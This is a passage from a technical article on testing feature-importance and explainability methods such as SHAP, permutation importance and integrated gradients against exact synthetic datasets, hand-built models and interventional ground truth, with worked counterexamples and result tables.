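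However, most random functions have no known formula for their importances. Puy and colleagues suggest building them from components that would allow exact calculation, but leave this for future work. Until then, the reference values are estimates with errors of their own. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) tests an estimator on 500 random functions with ten inputs, using 2,000 observations for the estimator and a Monte Carlo sample of size 2,000 for the reference. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the reference. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) combines functions that have exact values, including Ishigami's, with others whose references come from much larger samples of at least 65,536 points. Repeating the calculation of those references with 14 other random seeds changed the results by no more than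 0.001.

A tester can vary small discrete datasets without introducing any sampling noise. Three binary features allow only 2⁸ = 256 rules for a binary outcome, so a tester could build an exact dataset for each rule and compute all the importances by program. For uneven probabilities, the program can pick a random whole number of rows for each combination of features and outcome. The resulting table is exact for the distribution with those proportions. A success rate over such tables would still depend on how the program picks them, and random tables may look little like users' data.

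### Using both kinds of draw

The three approaches answer different questions:

| | Fixed draw | Random draws from a known distribution | Randomly generated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | Derived; exact for the table itself | Derived for the distribution; the table differs by chance | Usually estimated |
| Noise in the rows | None | Present; repetition measures it | Usually present |
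| Bias, variance and interval coverage | Not measurable | Measurable at each sample size | Measurable if the reference is accurate enough |
| Prediction of unseen cases | Not tested if the table is also the training set | Tested | Tested if the method trains a model |
| Suitable features | Few and discrete | Many, discrete or continuous | Many, discrete or continuous |
| Runs needed | One, or several for random methods | Dozens for averages, about 1,000 for coverage | Hundreds of functions |
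| Main weakness | Exact ties and a narrow choice of datasets | Several kinds of error mixed together | Errors in the reference |

A tester can combine them in this order:

1. Choose the importance target and derive its values before running any method.
2. Run the method on an exact dataset about twenty times with different random seeds. The average shows the systematic error, and the spread shows the randomness of training and of the method.
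3. Copy every row ten times to detect dependence on the number of rows. Then use a slightly unbalanced exact table, with newly derived importances, to detect effects of ties.
4. Train on random draws of the sizes that users have, and evaluate on the exact table. The difference from the target is now model error, plus any approximation in the method.
5. Replace the exact evaluation table with random rows as well. Record the bias, the spread and the coverage of any intervals over many draws.
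6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on distributions that a program generates at random, and report how often the method fails along with its average error.

An error in step 2 that persists in step 3 points to the method, its default settings or a mismatch with the target. If the error first appears in step 4, the training data are too few or too noisy for the model. If it first appears in step 5, a larger evaluation sample should reduce it.

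## What exact datasets have shown about existing methods

Pries and colleagues used their 28 exact datasets to test every importance method for classification that they could find in R or Python or easily program themselves. They counted 196 base methods. Many of these work with several kinds of model, which brought the total to 468 variants, including their own method. They ran each variant once per dataset, with default settings and a one-hour limit.

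They then turned the properties they had proved for their own method into 18 tests. A variant failed a test if any of that test's datasets produced a counterexample, with a tolerance of 0.01. Their own method passed all 18, as the proofs guaranteed. No other variant passed more than 11, and 424 of the 468 failed more than half.

The table gives the number of variants that passed each test, including the authors' own. The last three columns show how three hypothetical methods would do. One gives every feature a score of 0, and the other two return the exact marginal and the exact conditional importance, respectively, both computed with the Berkelmans-Pries dependency.

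| Requirement | Variants passing | All zeros | Exact marginal | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores add up to the total dependency | 1 | fail | fail | fail |
| 2. An added feature without new information leaves the sum unchanged | 92 | pass | fail | fail |
| 3. Interchangeable features score the same | 45 | pass | pass | pass |
| 4. No score is below 0 | 438 | pass | pass | pass |
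| 5. No score is above 1 | 200 | pass | pass | pass |
| 6. A score is at least the feature's own dependency divided by the number of features | 97 | fail | pass | fail |
| 7. No score exceeds the total dependency | 132 | pass | pass | pass |
| 8. Null features score 0 | 283 | pass | pass | pass |
| 9. Only null features score 0 | 97 | fail | fail | fail |
| 10. One informative and two null features score 1, 0, 0 | 31 | fail | pass | pass |
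| 11. A feature that determines the outcome has the top score | 141 | pass | pass | pass |
| 12. Coarser bins never raise a score | 241 | pass | pass | pass |
| 13. Adding a feature can raise another's score | 243 | fail | fail | pass |
| 14. Adding a feature can lower another's score | 314 | fail | fail | pass |
| 15. A clone does not raise the original's score | 365 | pass | pass | pass |
| 16. The order of the features does not matter | 172 | pass | pass | pass |
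| 17. XOR features score 1/2 each | 13 | fail | fail | fail |
| 18. The probability datasets score p and 1 − p | 5 | fail | pass | pass |
| Tests passed | | 10 | 12 | 13 |

An exact measure of conditional importance would thus fail five tests. For XOR, it would give each feature an importance of 1, because removing either one destroys all the information, and Pries and colleagues would count that as an error. A Shapley calculation with scaled mutual information would fail only test 6, whose bound contains Pries and colleagues' own dependency function. The tests therefore mostly favor the Shapley formula, and a method with a different target fails some of them for that reason alone. But a difference in target can't fully explain the results of existing methods, because even the best of them passed fewer tests than either of the exact measures in the table.

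One of the 20 best performers is called "null" and is apparently a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the most common outcome. It passed 10 tests and failed 8, exactly the result that scoring every feature zero would produce, and it beat at least 424 of the other entries. Pries and colleagues warn that the tests differ in difficulty and say they were not trying to find the fairest ranking. The number of tests passed is a poor summary of performance, and the kinds of failure are more informative.

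### Wrong units

Pries and colleagues do not mention rescaling the scores before comparing them with the derived values, and the results suggest that they did not. The random forest whose two runs appeared in the previous section returned scores between 11.4 and 37.7, and 267 variants failed the requirement that no score exceed 1.

Test 10 shows how much this matters. Its dataset has one feature that equals the outcome and two null features. The informative feature got a wrong score from 360 variants, while each null feature got one from fewer than 90. So even if no variant got both null features wrong, at least 232 of the 413 failures came from variants that gave both null features 0 and the informative one something other than 1. Dividing each score by the total would turn these scores into 1, 0, 0, unless the informative feature's score was close to 0.

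With a fixed tolerance, methods that report scores in large units are also more likely to fail tests that have nothing to do with units. The random forest gave two identical columns scores of 12.1 and 11.7, and the difference of 0.4 fails the symmetry test. As shares of the total, the scores differ by 0.004 and would pass.

Rescaling all the scores would create a different problem. Three random forest variants got the sum of the scores right on every dataset except the null ones, where it should be 0, which is what happens when a program rescales its scores to total 1 even if they are only noise. It would be best to report raw scores for the null datasets and shares of the total for the others.

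### Wrong order

Test 11 comes closest to measuring only ranking. It requires that no feature score higher than one that completely determines the outcome, and 326 variants failed it. Rescaling the scores cannot correct a wrong order, so these failures look more serious than those on test 5.

The number is probably too high. Some of the datasets contain two features that both determine the outcome, such as Y² and Y³, and the test requires each to score within 0.01 of the top score. A random forest that scored them 30.2 and 30.5 would fail because of the units of its scores and a little randomness, even if it ranked both far above everything else.

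Another oddity appears in the probability datasets, in which a hidden switch selects the first feature with probability p. Pries and colleagues noticed that variants failed less often when p was below 1/2 than in the counterpart dataset with 1 − p. For example, 412 variants gave the feature with an importance of 0.1 a wrong score when it was the first column, and 435 did when it was the second. In all four such pairs of datasets, fewer variants failed on each feature when p was below 1/2.

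They find this unexpected because they regard the two datasets of a pair as identical up to the order of features and rows, which is not quite correct. With 1,000 rows, the row in which both features and the outcome are 0 occurs 25 times for p = 0.1 and 225 times for p = 0.9, and reordering cannot change that. Turning one dataset into the other requires swapping the columns and reversing the scales, replacing each feature value x by 3 − x and each outcome y by 1 − y. A variant that gave different scores may therefore have reacted to the direction of the scale rather than the order of the columns. Neither should affect importance, but a programmer would look for the two faults in different places. Test 16 also uses these pairs, so its 288 failures are not a count of methods that depend on column order.

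### Missed interactions

Only 12 existing variants passed the XOR test, which combines the plain XOR dataset with a version that has a third, null feature. Some methods may have got the plain version right by accident. For example, one common score for a single feature is the chance that it ranks a random case with outcome 1 above a random case with outcome 0. A feature that is useless on its own scores 1/2, which happens to be the required answer for both XOR features, but a null feature wrongly scores 1/2 too. Pries and colleagues report that one support vector method gave each feature 0.5 on the null datasets.

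The probability datasets look harder, since only four existing variants passed all eleven: mutual information, a consistency measure from rough set theory, Fechner's correlation and one random forest score. Yet the first three cannot detect interactions between features, and they gave every feature in the XOR test a score of 0.

The probability datasets don't test for interactions. The first feature adds p whether or not the second is known, so its marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are all equal. Even a statistic as simple as Fechner's correlation can find this value. It is the share of rows in which the feature and the outcome lie on the same side of their averages, minus the share in which they lie on opposite sides. When the switch selects the first feature, the two always lie on the same side, and otherwise they do so half of the time, so the correlation is p.

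The ordinary Pearson correlation fails here for an equally superficial reason. The switch makes the feature vary in ways that are irrelevant to the outcome, so the correlation equals p/√(1 + p(1 − p)), which is 0.447 instead of 0.5 at p = 1/2. Of the existing methods, only the random forest score passed tests 10, 17 and 18, which all prescribe exact values.

### What a pass or a failure proves

If a method gives a null feature a score of 0.2 on one exact dataset, the claim that it always gives null features 0 is false, however well it does on other datasets. But as Pries and colleagues say, passing a test does not prove that a method has the property, only that these datasets contain no counterexample. A pass can mean little, as the ten passes of the "null" entry show.

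A counterexample refutes only the claim it contradicts. Someone who uses permutation importance has not claimed that the scores add up to 1, so test 1 does not refute anything they believe. The result also applies only to the program as tested. A failure in a single run with default settings refutes the claim that the program returns the right value every time, but the method might still return it on average or with deeper trees.

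Passing tests proves a general claim in one situation, when the claim covers a finite class of cases and the tester checks all of them without finding a counterexample.

### Every Boolean function of four variables

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made such a complete check of SHAP's definition of local importance. They checked all Boolean functions of three and four variables, meaning all rules that turn three or four bits into one output bit. Four bits have 16 combinations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and explaining each rule's output at each of its 16 inputs makes 1,048,576 cases. The rule itself is the model, so no errors can come from training or from sampling rows. They treat all inputs as equally likely, so SHAP's v(S) is the rule's average output over the inputs that match the explained input on S.

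They compared the exact scores with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

One rule outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 form the only minimal set that guarantees this output, so x₃ is irrelevant. The exact SHAP scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8, so SHAP gives some importance to an irrelevant feature.

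The four-variable results show how many rules have at least one input with each kind of conflict:

| Conflict | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |

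The shares overstate how often conflicts occur, because a rule is counted if even one of its 16 inputs has a conflict. The wrong order in the second row occurs in 105,184 rule-input pairs, about 10% of the total. Most of the 65,536 rules also look nothing like a trained model. But Huang and Marques-Silva also found the wrong order in models built from six public datasets, at between 3% and 59% of the inputs. They then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that rules with such conflicts exist for any number of features.

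### One counterexample in full

In more than 1,500 of the four-variable cases, every irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than every relevant one. The published example is easy to rebuild. (The paper prints the rule as 17 digits where 16 are needed, but without the last digit it gives the published scores.)

The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if the other three bits are 000, 011 or 101, and 1 otherwise. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0, 1), where the output is 1.

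The last three bits of this input are 001, and each of the three exceptions differs from 001 in exactly one bit. If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all fixed, the output is 1 for either value of x₁. If any one of them is free, flipping it produces an exception, and the output is 0 when x₁ = 0. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and x₁ is irrelevant.

For the SHAP scores, it turns out that v depends only on whether x₁ is known and on how many of the other three are:

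| Others known | v without x₁ | v with x₁ = 0 | x₁ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13/16 | 5/8 | −3/16 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Across all orders, x₁ comes first, second, third and last equally often, so its score is the average of the last column, −11/64 ≈ −0.172. The four scores must add up to 1 − 13/16 = 3/16. The other three features are interchangeable in the calculation, so each scores (3/16 + 11/64)/3 = 23/192 ≈ 0.120, which leaves x₁, the one irrelevant feature, with the largest absolute score.

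### A conflict between two definitions

These numbers are all exact, so poor approximation cannot explain the disagreement. Both statements about x₁ are true. Learning that x₁ = 0 lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 5/8, because x₁ = 1 would have guaranteed an output of 1. But x₁ = 0 is not part of any minimal reason for the output. Approximation is a separate problem. In another experiment by Huang and Marques-Silva, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs.

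The case against SHAP therefore also needs the premise that Shapley values, if they capture relative importance correctly, should be tightly connected with the features that logical explanations select. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states this premise openly. Someone who rejects it can reply that Shapley values and logical explanations measure different things.

Huang and Marques-Silva's *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists this reply among the objections to their earlier reports and answers it in two ways. First, they prove that a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. In the example above, flipping any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ changes the output to 0, while flipping x₁ leaves it unchanged. Second, they quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose 2010 paper SHAP builds on, as promising that a feature with no influence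 on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

The second answer depends on what "influence" means. Shapley's theorem requires a score of 0 only for features that add nothing to any set, and x₁ adds something to most sets. The counterexample is therefore consistent with the theorem, though it refutes an everyday reading of it.

The usefulness of that reading depends on the question. Huang and Marques-Silva also examined a published decision tree for a medical diagnosis. One patient's age and place of residence are sufficient for the tree to predict the disease. The absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding in the skin, is therefore irrelevant to the prediction, but its SHAP score is −0.143, three times the size of the score for place of residence. A doctor who asks why the tree made this prediction can ignore the missing spots, but their negative score is useful to one who wants to know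 which findings count against the diagnosis.

The opposite conflict, a relevant feature with a score of 0, is harder to defend. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two binary features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone determines that the output is 1. The average output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known and 5/4 when only x₂ is known. Learning x₁ therefore raises the average output by 1/4 if x₁ comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if x₁ comes second, which averages to a score of 0. The score of x₂ is 1/4, although x₂ has no effect once x₁ is known.

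x₁ scores 0 here because two effects cancel, and a reader cannot tell this 0 from that of a null feature. The effects can cancel because SHAP's v, unlike the Berkelmans-Pries dependency, can fall as more features become known. If v never falls, only null features score 0. With outputs a and b in the first two rows, x₁ scores (4 − a − 3b)/8, so the effects cancel exactly only if a + 3b = 4. But slightly different outputs would still give x₁ a score near 0 and x₂ a score near 1/4. To answer the objection that such tables are artificial, Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same defect.

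They also respond to a defence of SHAP in a 2025 paper by He and Shaposhnik, which acknowledges the method's limitations but points to its extensive use and the discoveries it has contributed to. The response, that popularity cannot establish rigour, is right as far as the definition goes. Successful use could still be evidence that the conflicts seldom mislead people in practice, but showing this would take studies of users' decisions rather than citation counts.

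### Changing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva wrote in 2023 that "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". They have since narrowed their criticism to the choice of v. With Létoffé, they now keep the Shapley formula but replace v with the sufficiency function from *The Explanation Game*, so v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so this v never falls either, and a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the four-bit example, the scores become 0 for x₁ and 1/3 for each of the others.

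Other researchers have proposed different repairs. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several from 2023 and 2024, including one that uses power indices, which are formulas for how much influence each member of a voting body has. The sufficiency version is still being developed. Marques-Silva presented it as nuSHAP in a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

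The new function also has counterexamples if one expects scores to reflect probabilities. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant passes an income check, which half of all applicants do, and is not on a fraud list, which contains 10% of them independently of income. For an approved applicant, both facts are necessary and together sufficient, so the new scores are 1/2 each. Under SHAP's definition, the average approval rate is 0.45 with nothing known, 0.9 given the passed check and 0.5 given the clean record, so the scores are 0.475 for income and 0.075 for the fraud list. An applicant who asks what set them apart from others would find SHAP's scores more informative, since nearly everyone has a clean record.

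The two definitions also often disagree on real data. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for data on iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. This comparison has no reference values, so it cannot show which ranking is better. Part of the disagreement may come from SHAP's approximations.

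For complex models, checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes too long, so nuSHAP checks only the rows of a sample. It counts a set as sufficient if no sampled row with the same values for those features has a different prediction. A single continuous feature can pass this check because no other row shares its value. The Berkelmans-Pries dependency has the same weakness on tables with continuous features.

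## Whether a trained model shares the dataset's importances

Pries and colleagues derived their reference values from the distribution of the data, but SHAP and permutation importance score the inputs of a trained model, which may have learned a different rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's predictions. The second kind includes any misleading correlations the model relies on. For example, if income determines default but a lender's model uses only the postcode, a score of zero for income correctly describes the model but not the data.

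Many benchmarks train a model on synthetic data and then compare its explanations with the importances of the data. They rely on an inference with three premises:

1. The importances of the data are known.
2. The trained model computes the same function that generated the outcomes.
3. The importance method uses the model only at inputs where the two functions agree.

If all three are true, a correct method's scores should match the reference values. VXAI, an online catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI, says the "central assumption" of such comparisons is that accurate predictions imply the intended reasoning. It adds that synthetic datasets sometimes permit more than one line of reasoning. Deriving the reference values mathematically establishes the dataset's importances, but a model that makes no errors may still reason differently, in which case a correct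 method's scores may not match those values.

### What perfect accuracy settles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. When they showed it the shapes separately, it got both edge shapes right but only one of the two central shapes, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that it ignored the central shapes. The experiment is tiny, and images with nothing at the edge were new to the network. Even so, a network could ignore the central shapes and make no errors on this dataset, because either shape in an image is enough to identify its class.

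If an exact dataset contains every combination of feature values, only one function fits it perfectly. The XOR table, for example, has all four possible two-bit inputs. A sample of ten-bit inputs that covers 180 of the 1,024 combinations doesn't determine the labels of the other 844, so 2⁸⁴⁴ different yes-or-no rules fit it perfectly.

"No errors" has to refer to the model's numerical output, because a model can classify every case correctly and still have different importances from the dataset. Suppose a model of XOR gives probabilities of 0.1 for (0, 0), 0.9 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 0.4 for (1, 1). With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies all four cases correctly. At (1, 0), however, its exact SHAP scores are 0.125 and −0.025, whereas a model that outputs the correct 0 or 1 for every case has scores of 0.25 each.

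The table must also contain all possible combinations of feature values, not only those that occur in the distribution. If a clone of X₁ is added to the XOR table, the table contains only four of the eight combinations of three bits. One model can compute the XOR of X₂ and X₁, another can compute the XOR of X₂ and the clone, and both fit every row. Shuffling the column of X₁ raises the first model's error rate from 0 to one half and leaves the second model's at 0.

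The probability dataset has the same gap, though it is harder to see. Its two features are always both even or both odd, so only eight of the sixteen combinations occur. One model can tell which feature the hidden switch selected by checking whether X₁ is even, and another can do so by checking X₂. Neither model makes any errors. At p = 1/2, shuffling X₁ makes the first model wrong in 37.5% of rows and the second in 25%. These figures are reversed for X₂. Permutation importance therefore ranks X₁ first for the first model and X₂ first for the second, which describes each model correctly even though both features have a derived importance of 1/2.

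### Inputs outside the table

A model that fits all four XOR rows can still differ from another such model between the rows. Two formulas show this:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2,\qquad g(x)=(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The functions f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ − x₂)² both equal XOR at the four binary points. Their difference, f − g, is x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂), which is 0 at those points and positive everywhere else in the unit square. The gradient of f is (1 − 2x₂, 1 − 2x₁), and that of g is (2(x₁ − x₂), −2(x₁ − x₂)). At (1, 1) they are (−1, −1) and (0, 0). A method that reports these gradients is correct for both functions, but a tester who compared them with a single reference value from the table would count at least one as an error.

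Whether other methods distinguish the two formulas depends on the inputs they use. The table gives the scores at (1, 1):

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| SHAP, averaging over the four rows | −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| SHAP, replacing a feature by its mean of 1/2 | −1/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (1/2, 1/2) | −1/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 |
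| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the version of SHAP that averages over the rows must give the same importances for every model that fits the table. The agreement in the last row is a coincidence. Adding the term x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ to either formula keeps its values at the binary points the same but changes the integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (−1/6, 1/6).

When features depend on one another, a method can also evaluate the model on rows that aren't in the table by combining ordinary values in a new way, as shuffling does with the clone. This problem is part of a long dispute about SHAP. The "interventional" version sets features to new values regardless of the others, while the "conditional" version averages only over cases that fit the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional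 version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* finds serious difficulties with both versions; the conditional one, for example, needs a further model of how the features are related. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

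Exact conditional averages use only the combinations of feature values that occur in the exact table, so they are the same for every model that fits it, even when some features are copies of others. They therefore give equal scores to a copy the model uses and a copy it ignores. The interventional version can score the copies differently, but the tester then needs to know what the model outputs for combinations missing from the table.

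### Models built by hand

One remedy is to write the model instead of training it. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of an image network by hand so that it finds the colour covering the most pixels. Its building block is a detector for a whole number N, made from the standard operation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

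For whole numbers, I_{>i} is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. I_N is built from these functions and is 1 only at x = N. Three I_N detectors recognize the red, green and blue values of a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Every pixel in the coloured patches adds one to a count, so all of them matter equally.

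Zhang and colleagues required an F1 score of at least 0.5 for a method to pass. This score combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the method finds. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference image (0, 0, 0) but passed with one in the true background colour (20, 20, 20). LIME passed or failed depending on how another program had divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

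Zhang and colleagues also measured how inputs that a model has never encountered affect tests of importance methods. In one version of the network, extra channels respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. They ranked the methods by three common tests that alter pixels and measure how the output changes, then compared these rankings with the one based on the known truth. The erratic channels lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion test, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. The size of these drops depends on how erratic they made the network, but the insertion test ranked the methods poorly even without the extra channels.

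*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to small, separate behaviours, much as programmers test one function at a time. Its tabular datasets come with hand-built networks that, for example, add up weighted features, let one feature cancel another, or let a binary switch change another feature's weight. Lee, Wong and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the mean squared difference from the reference scores for integrated gradients (IG) and for Shapley value sampling, which averages over randomly chosen feature orders. The last column gives the trained network's prediction error.

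| Behaviour | IG, hand-built | IG, trained | Shapley, hand-built | Shapley, trained | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Switched weight | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.160 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

Most errors were larger for the trained networks, which Lee and colleagues expected because those networks do not follow the intended rules exactly. Explanations could fail to match even when predictions were accurate. For AND, the trained network's prediction error was only 0.001, but the error of integrated gradients rose from 0 to 0.044.

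The opposite problem occurs with cancellation. Integrated gradients did almost three times worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one. In the hand-built network, conflicting features push the hidden layer's gradients to zero, so both features get a score of zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, which makes such zeros rarer. A method can therefore fail because of how someone happened to wire the hand-built network.

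The network's function is known exactly, but the reference scores still depend on the order chosen for adding features. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 3. XAI-Units turns on the switch first, which changes nothing while x is 0, and then adds x. This gives c a score of 0 and x a score of 3. The Shapley formula averages over both orders and gives c a score of 1 and x a score of 2. For cancelling features, XAI-Units adds x before the feature that cancels it. An exact Shapley calculation must therefore differ from the reference in both cases, and at least part of the errors of 0.073 and 0.055 arises because the two methods define the scores differently.

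Such tests work best when the correct answer is the same for every target. One XAI-Units dataset contains features that have no effect on the predicted probabilities. The DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, nevertheless gave these features large scores, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to exactly 0.

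Both groups acknowledge that their networks may not represent trained networks. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pries and colleagues treat passing a test as proof.

### Measuring importance by intervention

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained model and measure the true importances on it. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures from which software can remove parts such as a beak or a wing. The importance of a part is the model's output for the complete bird minus its output without that part. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the edited pictures resemble those the model was trained on. The method doesn't require the model to have learned the intended rule or to perform well, and one of their models had an F1 score of only 0.63.

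They extended the approach to black-and-white silhouettes, to time series that trace a bird's outline, and to tables. For the tables, they use three features that each take one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2}>0.6$$

The intervention lowers one feature by a step of 0.01, which keeps the input on the grid and requires no reference value. The feature's importance is the resulting drop in the model's output. There are about 1.03 million possible inputs, and the training set had about four million rows.

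The table shows how well nine methods matched the measured importances. The similarity score scales both sets of importances to a total of 1, takes the smaller value for each feature and adds these up, so 1 means complete agreement.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| LORE (local decision rules) | – | – | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
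| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |

The near-perfect 0.980 is less impressive than it looks, because the reference values are very nearly gradients. Each is the change in output over a small step, divided by the size of the step. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP instead compared each feature with a baseline of 0, so they measured something different from the reference values.

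The two questions can have very different answers. For the sum in the rule above at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.3, lowering each feature by one step gives importance shares of 0.20, 0.54 and 0.27, while setting each feature to 0 gives 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09. The shares differ because the sine curve of x₁ has nearly levelled off by 0.9, but x₁ still contributes most of the total. Both sets are correct, though their similarity is only 0.45. The gradient has a similarity of 0.99 with the one-step shares. If the reference shares had come from setting features to 0, the methods with a zero reference would have had the advantage.

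However, using the same intervention as the reference does not guarantee a good score. For the silhouettes, the reference came from setting a part's pixels to 0. LIME and Kernel SHAP also replaced pixels with 0, but they had the lowest similarities. They divided the image into segments that need not correspond to parts such as a beak or a wing, so their units of explanation differed from the reference's.

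Removing one feature at a time also misses redundancy. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is 1, then at (1, 1) removing either feature alone does not change the output. Both features therefore get a measured importance of 0, although together they determine the output. A tester could remove groups of features and apply the Shapley formula, but would again be choosing a target.

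### Training data that leave one solution

A tester can also design the training data so that a model has to use the intended features to perform well. XAI-Units compares two versions of an image dataset. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often on every background, while in the imbalanced version, certain shapes tend to appear on certain backgrounds. For a convolutional network, integrated gradients placed 95% of the attribution on or next to the shape in the balanced version and 53% in the imbalanced one. The network was also more accurate on the imbalanced images (92.5% against 86.2%) because the background helped.

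A vision transformer trained on the balanced images had only 68% of the attribution on the shape. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers can combine information from distant parts of an image more freely. The balanced design ensures only that the background does not reveal the class, so it does not show whether the model used the background in some way or the method credited it wrongly.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of control to draw a stronger conclusion. Its dataset places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% test accuracy, and the paper infers from this that the regions they use match the shapes. It then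 uses the shapes as ground truth to compare metrics for judging explanations.

The control and the accuracy together make it unlikely that the networks identified classes from the background alone, but they don't show that a network used the whole shape. It might recognize a filled square from its corners and a small patch of its interior. Domeniconi and colleagues compare maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern. If the network used only a fifth of the shape's pixels, a map that marked exactly those pixels would score √0.2 ≈ 0.45 against the whole shape. A map that marked the whole shape and an equally large area of background would score 0.71, despite being less accurate about the model. Domeniconi and colleagues partly guard against this by repeating the comparison on FunnyBirds, where the importances come from interventions.

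In an exact table, a tester can check whether a feature is necessary by looking for two rows that differ only in that feature and have different outcomes. If such rows exist, no model can fit the table without using the feature. Both XOR features pass this check, as do all three bits of the three-bit number, but neither of two identical copies does. The control therefore excludes clones and perfect proxies, which is a drawback because importance methods disagree most on them. Necessity also does not determine the size of the score. Both features are necessary in f and in g, but their gradients still differ.

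### Suppressor variables

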